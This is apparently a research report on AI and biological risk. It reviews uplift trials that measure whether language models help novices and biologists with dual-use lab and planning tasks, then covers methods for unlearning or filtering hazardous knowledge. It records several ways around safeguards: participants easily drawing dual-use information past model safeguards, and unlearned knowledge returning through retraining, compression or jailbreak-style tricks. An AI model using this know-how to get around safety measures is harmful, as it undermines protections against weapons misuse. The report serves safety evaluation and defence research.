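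An uplift trial tests this by giving two groups the same task, the same time and the same access to the internet, and letting only one group use models as well. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that neither group starts with an advantage except by chance. Ideally, whoever marks the results doesn't know which group produced them. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the models are the likely cause. Researchers often report the difference as a risk ratio:

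risk ratio = success rate with models / success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 2 means models doubled the success rate, and a ratio of 1 means they made no difference. The comparison with the internet-only group also tests the objection that the information is already public.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but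 the virus was harmless. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. Then 77 people got access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. They could watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but could not post questions or message anyone for help. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

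The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks, one of which was cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

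Cell culture provides the best evidence that the models helped. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance. Excluding people who dropped out can also distort a comparison, although here the two groups lost almost the same number. However, participants with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

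Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could reduce the chance of success, have no effect, or more than double it. The estimated probability that models help at all was about 86%.

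The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. But anyone who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the later ones, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. If one more person had succeeded with models and one fewer without them, the group with models would have done better. The trial's result is therefore not evidence that models made novices worse at the tasks.

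The trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Because so few participants finished, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Doubling the internet group's odds would raise its completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

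A very large effect is much harder to reconcile with the results. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked biology experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to forecast the outcome. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish. The group with models had 77 people, so 27% would have been about 21 people, but four finished.

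The forecasters' main mistake may have been underestimating how hard the tasks were. Their figures imply that models would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). But even a ratio of 2.62, applied to the internet group's completion rate, would mean that only about 17% of novices with models finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws a similar conclusion, with "some confidence" that there was no large effect and signs of modest help with individual tasks.

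A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States adds little evidence. In 2025, ten employees attempted a harmless genetic-engineering task, some with a model and some without. Those with a model did slightly better, but with only ten people the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Novices at a computer

A trial on computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks with or without models, and had up to 13 hours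 for the hardest.

Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, as in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain why the results were so different. The difference more likely comes from the tasks, because a model can often supply the whole answer to a test question, but somebody still has to do a laboratory task by hand.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But a critic points out in the blog post *Novice Uplift?* that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which is only 3.4 times as high. Rounding cannot account for the difference. The headline figure is probably an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer:

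odds ratio = (0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9

Rounding could explain the remaining gap, since accuracies of 4.8% and 17.3% would give an odds ratio of about 4.15. Odds ratios are standard in statistics, but describing one as "4.16 times more accurate" is misleading, because the same odds ratio would raise accuracy from 50% to only 81%.

The critic is also right that 17% is a low score, but the tests are very hard, and expert virologists average only about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts on four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those. The comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

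Models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or failed to use good answers, so someone better at using models might gain more from them than these novices did. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

The trial has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and a few found some of the questions posted online. Most of these ten earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persevere when they had no model to help. According to *Novice Uplift?*, the only task that tested dual-use abilities produced the noisiest results.

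### Trained biologists with newer models

Someone with a doctorate in biology is probably more likely than a novice to succeed with a model's help, because they can ask better questions and already know how to work in a laboratory. Most of the published evidence about such people comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, reported in its system cards.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with running an uplift trial. In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude gave participants notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude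 Opus 4 under stricter protections.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a harder test, given to biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

Protocols from the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than those from six people with only the internet. Protocols from ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. No protocol was complete, and even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. It also stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

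Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a biologist, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. The groups are too small for the difference from 4.3 to be meaningful, but the biologists do not seem to have added much. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found with novices.

In June 2026, Anthropic asked five teams to plan a catastrophic attack with help from Claude Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, with the least on acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. In a separate trial, Anthropic reports significant uplift for seven chemists who used the model, compared with three who had only the internet. The comparison group was so small that one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the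 result.

In one defensive exercise, teams of two planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

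Every team used the model, so the exercise did not directly measure what they could have done without it. The figure of 72.5 days is the graders' guess. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. Both results may be mostly due to chance. But Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the difference in knowledge.

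The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes a further exercise in November. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Because the exercises used different problems, the 15 days do not mean that Mythos 5.2 saves less time than Mythos 5 did.

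These trials are small, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in their results, although it hired outside graders for many of them. The trials provide fairly convincing evidence that recent models help trained people write better plans faster. But they measured plans and protocols rather than laboratory work, so they do not show that any of the plans would work, and the graders' comments suggest that most would not.

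### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

One way to read the trials is that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for the skill that comes from practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If an attacker mainly lacks this skill, even a chatbot that explains virology perfectly may not help much.

Some of Active Site's laboratory results support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos can show manual techniques. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Even professional scientists report that AI helps them less in the laboratory than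 elsewhere, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026), which discusses a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT.

But the cell culture results suggest that hands-on skill doesn't explain everything. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group still succeeded, and models seemed to help more with this task than with any other. Participants did much worse at a task that began with a planning problem they could have solved entirely on a computer.

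In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined that task using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that the models had often given wrong advice. Many of the 56 people in the group with models who had requested the right materials had also requested wrong ones, and some then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, which in the original analysis had made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

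By the new count, only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied. Another 31 people had requested materials but ended up with an unworkable plan. If the models had given those 31 correct advice and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12.

This estimate is probably too high. People who arrived at a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been more capable in the laboratory, and some of the others might have failed for a different reason. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how the others would have done with the right plan. Still, the count is good evidence that many failures began with the model's mistakes rather than with the participants' laboratory work.

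Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But better answers on the planning problem would not help with every part of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory results, which can include failed experiments and ambiguous images. GPT-6 Astra did better on the tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says that models still fall short.

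The laboratory trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, and even weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do. Trained people may well gain more, because they already have some of the hands-on skill that a model cannot supply and are better able to notice its mistakes. Anthropic found that the more expertise people had, the more Mythos 5 helped them with scientific tasks. It also found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while novices tended to carry the errors into their plans.

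This is a reason to worry about trained people, but it doesn't measure what they can do. Their plans still had critical gaps with every model Anthropic tested on weapons scenarios. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5.5 showed no improvement over Mythos 5.1 on several of the weaknesses that keep its models from replacing rare weapons expertise. A state or a well-funded group might get around the gaps by hiring someone who can find them.

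A laboratory trial that gave trained biologists the latest models would answer more of this question than another test of written plans. But it would be expensive, and its results would be out of date by publication. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the full results in February 2026, while developers kept releasing new models. Researchers could shorten the delay by testing only the parts of the work where newer models have improved most, but they would learn less about whether anyone could complete the whole process.

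Even a large uplift in the laboratory would raise the danger by a smaller amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

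## Can hazardous knowledge be removed from a trained model?

Current evidence suggests that developers can only partly remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers call the attempt unlearning. It can make the model much less likely to give out the knowledge, but much of the knowledge usually returns if someone trains the model a little further. The best methods of 2026 resist this further training much better than earlier ones, but researchers have tested them only on fairly small models and on knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind.

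### From deleting a record to deleting a subject

Researchers first studied unlearning as a way to protect privacy. When a customer asks a company to erase her data under the GDPR, the company can delete her row from its database, but it may also have trained a model on that row and thousands of others. Bogen and colleagues point out that destroying the whole model over one request would be extreme, and that training a new one without her data is often too expensive. Researchers therefore looked for cheaper ways to get the same result as retraining.

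In the privacy version, the company knows what to remove because the request names a person. It also knows that the result should be identical to a model that was never trained on her records. Some methods guarantee this by organising the training in advance, so that the company has to redo only part of it. These methods don't work on a model trained in the ordinary way.

A developer worried about biological weapons has no such list. It has to assemble its own forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with material on which the model should perform as well as before. The model may keep hazardous knowledge that the developer overlooked if the forget set is too narrow, or lose ordinary medical knowledge if it is too broad.

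Even a complete list of documents might not be enough. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still produce a close likeness of Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs of the character.

### Rebuilding knowledge from harmless parts

A model may also be able to reconstruct knowledge that its developer has removed. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which draws on many facts and skills. A model that has lost a method of attacking software might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts, which the developer can't remove because every programmer who uses the model needs them. For this reason, Barez and colleagues consider privacy a more promising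 use of unlearning than safety.

Unlearning is less effective when a model can derive the removed knowledge from what remains. A model can work out from physics that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but it can't derive the date of a battle. Much of practical virology is more like the date, since somebody had to find it out by experiment. A capable model can find software flaws by studying the program, so unlearning probably has better prospects in biology than in cybersecurity.

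Barez and colleagues argue this mainly from principle and do not measure how often models reconstruct removed knowledge. In the experiments with code-named cities, models drew such conclusions unreliably, but the problem has presumably grown with newer models.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge, as researchers did with the models trained on filtered data. Bogen and colleagues cite research that calls this "ununlearning". Supplying the knowledge is less worrying than a full leak because the user must already have it.

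### Raising the loss

The simplest method of unlearning runs training backwards. A training algorithm measures a model's error on each token with a number called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the correct token)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct token a 90% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave the token a 1% chance. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss, while gradient ascent changes them to raise it on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting hazardous text.

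Gradient ascent can keep raising the loss without limit, and the weights it changes also serve other subjects. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 76.3% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give. But its score on MMLU, the general exam, also fell, from 60.3% to 23.5%, so it had lost nearly everything else too.

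Researchers try to limit the damage by also training the model to keep its performance on the retain set, or by using objectives that raise the loss less aggressively. Other methods don't raise the loss. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model to answer "I don't know", or fine-tuning it on altered text, such as Harry Potter with every name replaced. In a third approach, researchers train a copy of the model to be better at the unwanted subject, calculate how much each weight changed, and subtract those changes from the original model's weights.

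### RMU and circuit breaking

Li and colleagues developed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and built the WMDP benchmark partly to test such methods. As a model reads, the internal activity at each layer represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers. RMU picks a random direction in advance and trains the model to produce activity in that direction whenever it reads hazardous text, so the later layers receive something close to noise.

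Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the objective as a sum of two terms, which fine-tuning tries to make as small as possible:

total = forget term + α × retain term

forget term = average over the forget set of ‖new activity − c × u‖²

retain term = average over the retain set of ‖new activity − original activity‖²

Here u is the random direction, c sets how far in that direction the activity should go, and α sets how much the retain term counts. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists of numbers. RMU adds up these squared distances over all the tokens in a text. If the activity were just two numbers, (3, 4), and the target were (0, 10), the squared distance would be 3² + 6² = 45. The forget term shrinks as activity on hazardous text approaches the random target. The retain term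 stays small only if activity on other text remains close to that of an unaltered copy of the model.

RMU works better on some models than on others. Atil and colleagues tested it on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters and scored each from 0 to 1 on how well it lost hazardous knowledge while keeping general knowledge. RMU raised the score of Mistral 7B from 0.28 to 0.40 but changed the other three by no more than 0.01. Their own variant did better on three of the models but scored zero on Llama 3.1 8B, which means that model had lost its general knowledge as well. The best value of α also varied greatly between models, so a setting that works on one can fail on another.

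Circuit breaking also redirects harmful activity, but according to *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), it uses directions at right angles to the original ones, while RMU uses a random direction. Two lists of numbers are at right angles if multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results gives zero, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3). Later layers then have nothing of the original pattern to use.

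A related method, MLP breaking, shows how a training algorithm can aim for this. It uses the following penalty, in which the dot stands for multiplying pair by pair and adding:

penalty = (new activity · original activity) / ‖original activity‖²

The penalty is 1 if the activity has not changed and 0 if it is at right angles to the original. The method treats negative values as zero, so moving the activity past a right angle does not lower the penalty further.

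Neither kind of redirection necessarily erases knowledge. A model that produces noise whenever the subject is virology must still recognise virology. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from this injected noise rather than from removing knowledge.

### Why the knowledge comes back

A model that regains its old score when it is trained further after unlearning may simply have learned the subject again. To rule this out, researchers divide the facts into two groups that overlap as little as possible. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on the first and test it on the second. If it can now answer questions about the second group, which it wasn't retrained on, most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

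*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test on Llama 3.1 8B. RMU lowered the model's score on a set of WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. Retraining raised it to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the lost points. The paper also cites a 2024 evaluation of leading methods that found recovery rates above 88%.

The knowledge can even return by accident. Barez and colleagues report that a small amount of further training on harmless, unrelated material sometimes restores it. A company that trains an open-weight model to answer questions about its products could undo the unlearning without knowing it had been done.

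These results suggest that most unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, distinguishes three depths of removal. A model may merely stop expressing the knowledge, have a weaker internal representation of it, or truly forget it, becoming equivalent to a model trained without the data to be forgotten. The survey concludes that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, and that none of the families of methods it reviewed achieves this.

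That standard makes sense for open-weight models, but it is stricter than necessary for a closed model, where an attacker has far fewer ways to extract hidden knowledge.

### Compression can undo unlearning too

Developers and users often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, commonly by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of allowed values. Research published in 2025 found that this rounding could restore up to 83% of what a model had unlearned. In May 2026, Sadhu and colleagues proposed that this happens because unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding erases the change.

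They derive a limit on the size of the changes. If unlearning may do only a certain amount of damage to the retain set, then:

change per weight ≤ √(2 × permitted damage / (number of weights changed × sensitivity))

Sensitivity measures how strongly the retain set depends on those weights. If the changes are spread over all eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is about 0.0000022. The smallest gap between allowed values is about 0.00084, roughly 380 times larger. The effect is like raising a shop's prices by a quarter of a penny and then rounding them all to the nearest pound.

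The measured rebound was uneven and does not support the paper's introduction, which describes a steady rebound of six or seven points for gradient-based methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model treated with gradient ascent regained five percentage points in biology, from 26.0% to 31.0%. No other method's score on the three WMDP subjects rose by as much as three points, and several did not rise at all. On Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, one method's cybersecurity score rose from 27.0% to 40.3%, about halfway back to the original 53.7%.

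One reason may be that rounding does not cancel every small change. If a weight is close to the boundary between two allowed values, a small change can make it round to a different one, just as a price rounded to the nearest pound goes from £4 to £5 when it rises from £4.499 to £4.501. With eight billion weights, millions would be that close. Compression would then weaken the unlearning without always reversing it.

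Sadhu and colleagues also offer a remedy, MANSU, which edits only about 3% of the weights, chosen for their part in producing hazardous answers. It then enlarges any edit too small to survive rounding. MANSU lowered Llama's biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further to 39.0%, while the MMLU score fell by only three points. But 39.0% is still well above guessing, and Qwen 3 8B scored 58.1% after the same treatment.

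### Refusing more while knowing nearly as much

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) shows that two measures of success can differ widely. Ronchetti wanted to remove hazardous knowledge without harming the legitimate knowledge next to it. WMDP++ had exposed this kind of damage in earlier methods. The study used 2,595 pairs of questions, each with one hazardous and one harmless question from the same field.

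The method first records the model's internal activity on harmless questions and finds the directions that account for 95% of it. It then restricts every change to directions at right angles to these:

new output = W × h + ΔW × P × h

Here h is the incoming activity, W is the original set of weights in a layer, ΔW is the change to those weights, and P removes the protected directions from h. If h lies entirely within the protected directions, P × h is zero and the change has no effect. Ronchetti changed the last quarter of the layers, where the protected directions took up only about 8% of those available, leaving most directions free for unlearning. The method uses these free directions to raise the loss on hazardous cybersecurity text.

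Ronchetti tried this on four small open-weight models. The arrows in the table run from before unlearning to after it.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
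| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

The headline result comes from a separate test of Qwen3.5-4B, in which the share of open-ended hazardous requests the model answered fell from 17.9% to 1.5%, a reduction of 91.4%. The altered model's score on the multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the change greatly reduced hazardous answers but removed little of the underlying knowledge.

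SmolLM3-3B helps to explain why. It had almost never refused anything before the treatment, and it refused no more often afterwards. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. Only Granite-4.2-3B lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost a great deal of general knowledge too. The treated models still answered nearly all the harmless questions, but the study didn't check whether those answers were right.

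When Ronchetti tried to get around the change in Qwen3.5-4B, the altered model answered up to 15.8% of hazardous requests, compared with 37.4% for the untreated model under the same conditions. The change also appeared to resist retraining, since the multiple-choice score did not recover. This is very weak evidence, because the change had left the model answering only about 25 fewer of the 1,987 questions correctly. Ronchetti acknowledges this, and that the study did not compare the method with RMU or test it on any model with more than four billion parameters.

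### Changes that are harder to reverse

Two other studies from 2026 attribute the fragility of unlearning to the patterns of activity it changes. When a model processes text about biology, its activity varies in thousands of directions, but a few account for most of the variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sondej and colleagues found that the strongest directions were associated with words common throughout the subject, such as "virus" and "RNA", and even with "the" and "in", and the weaker ones with specialised content.

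Most unlearning methods mainly change the strong directions. This harms the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, which also relies on those directions, and it is easy to reverse because any further training on biology changes them too. Sondej and colleagues analysed weight changes and found that the 50 strongest directions accounted for 33% to 41% of the change from older unlearning methods and 34% of the change from retraining. Their own method, RepSelect, damps the strongest directions before each change, and only about 6% of its change was in those 50.

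The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five unlearning tasks, two of which used WMDP. After retraining, the drop in the probability of an unwanted answer, compared with the original model, was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best older method, with a median of 10 times. In biology, Llama's probability of recalling the answer was 1.7% after unlearning and 3.3% after retraining. MMLU scores stayed within one or two percent of the original.

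The ratios sometimes make the improvement look larger than it was. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions of ordinary text by a small fixed amount. This makes the comparison fair, but under such a tight limit RMU hardly reduced hazardous answers, so a reduction ten times as large can still be small. On a task about the abuse of animals, RepSelect lowered the probability of each token by only 13%. Sondej and colleagues reply that this compounds over many tokens, since 0.87 to the power of 50 is about 0.001. But that figure applies only to one particular 50-token answer, and a model can usually give the same advice in many different words.

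The researchers also list several limits. RepSelect changes only one type of model component, and they have not tried it on much larger collections of hazardous knowledge. They tested two of their three main attacks on only two models and two tasks. They designed one of these attacks to exploit how RepSelect works. It recovered less than ordinary retraining did, but they invite others to design better ones.

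Xiao and colleagues reach much the same diagnosis and give a formula for how quickly retraining restores each direction:

share restored ≈ 1 − e^(−k × variance × amount of retraining)

Variance measures how strongly activity varies in that direction, and k is a constant. If an attacker retrains a model long enough to restore 90% of the change in a strong direction, the same retraining restores only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula relies on a simplified, linear picture of training, so it is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting exact amounts.

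Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore excludes the strong directions when calculating how much knowledge it still has to remove. It works with other methods, including CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity questions.

| Method | MMLU score | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
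| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last row is a large improvement on RMU. After the correction for guessing, 31.6% means the model knew about 9% of the answers, compared with 43% before unlearning. In biology, the same combination scored 26.4% after retraining, which is close to guessing. But CIR accounts for most of the gain, and MCU adds little to RMU alone. The results also depend on the details of MCU. When the researchers left out one part of its calculation, the biology score after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% without MCU.

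Xiao and colleagues tested MCU against retraining, and say that other ways of recovering knowledge, such as compression, may require additional defences. Neither study tested a model with more than about 16 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in much larger models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

Making a model resist retraining has sometimes greatly reduced its general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compares methods on the small model Zephyr-7B, after adjusting each method so that the model scored about the same as guessing on hazardous knowledge. One method designed to resist retraining left the model with an MMLU score of 41.4%, while another left it with 53.5%. RepSelect and MCU are promising partly because they seem to avoid most of this loss.

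A developer could also train a new model from scratch to imitate the unlearned one, so that it doesn't inherit the hazardous knowledge still hidden in the old weights. Sondej and colleagues describe this as effective, but it costs about as much as pretraining. A developer with that much to spend could remove the hazardous material from the training data instead.

### The case for unlearning as one layer

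Unlearning is still useful for closed models, which Li and colleagues had in mind when they proposed it in 2024 as "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution". If a closed model no longer has the hazardous knowledge, a user who tricks it into ignoring its training to refuse gets nothing dangerous. Users also can't compress the model, and they can retrain it only if the developer offers that service. The developer can then repeat the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning.

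An extra layer of protection helps most when it fails for different reasons from the others. If a filter misses one dangerous answer in 100, and an unlearned model can still produce one in 10 of the dangerous answers it used to know, then only one in 1,000 gets through, provided the two failures are unrelated. But if unlearning has mainly taught the model to refuse, as with Qwen3.5-4B, a trick that defeats its ordinary refusals may defeat the unlearning too. The second layer would then add much less protection than the one-in-1,000 figure suggests.

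Unlearning can also weaken other safeguards. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Similarly, a model with no knowledge of a dangerous method may fail to recognise that it should refuse to help with part of it. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the knowledge in a separate filter that checks the conversation but never answers the user.

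Li and colleagues suggest keeping two versions of a closed model. The public would use the unlearned version, and approved users, such as vaccine researchers who need the removed knowledge, would get the original. This avoids the worst of the harm to legitimate science, but the developer must decide whom to approve and must protect the original weights from theft.

An open-weight developer can't divide its users in this way, and it gets only one attempt at removing the knowledge. It should therefore measure hazardous knowledge before and after retraining and compression, and base its release decision on the highest score. Xiao and colleagues warn against treating even robust unlearning as a complete guarantee. They recommend independent audits, access controls for high-risk uses and continued monitoring, though only the audits remain fully possible once the weights are public.

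## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out of a model during training?

A developer can keep much hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant text before training starts. In published tests, this data filtering has usually held up better under further training than safeguards that developers add to a finished model. But those safeguards are weak, and someone who has the missing text can often teach it to a filtered model for less than $100 in computing.

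### Removing whole documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and differed mainly in how much text related to biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these words to need further checking, so they were kept. A small language model then scored each remaining document for hazardous content, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold. This second stage is useful because a word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless documents, such as advice on washing lettuce. The second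 stage used about 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

The strongest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. This removed many harmless documents but was less likely to miss a hazardous one. Even so, the researchers measured no loss of general ability on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On the stricter of their two tests of biological proxy knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance.

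O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject with up to 10,000 more steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

The researchers also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the subject even harder to learn. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

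Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory method depends on exact facts found in only a small share of documents.

Several leading developers have said they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had explained precisely what it had filtered out or how well the filtering had worked. Reflection AI describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data for its open-weight model Beam. It leaves filters for specific harms to future models, which may be one reason Beam does so well on virology questions.

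### Removing single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to learn much about real weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

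In one study, researchers trained a classifier to use context to label each token as medical or not, so that "virus" would count as medical in an article about flu but not in one about computer security. During pretraining, they either replaced each medical token with a blank marker or left it in the text but did not train the model to predict it. Replacing the tokens removed more medical knowledge.

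Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well

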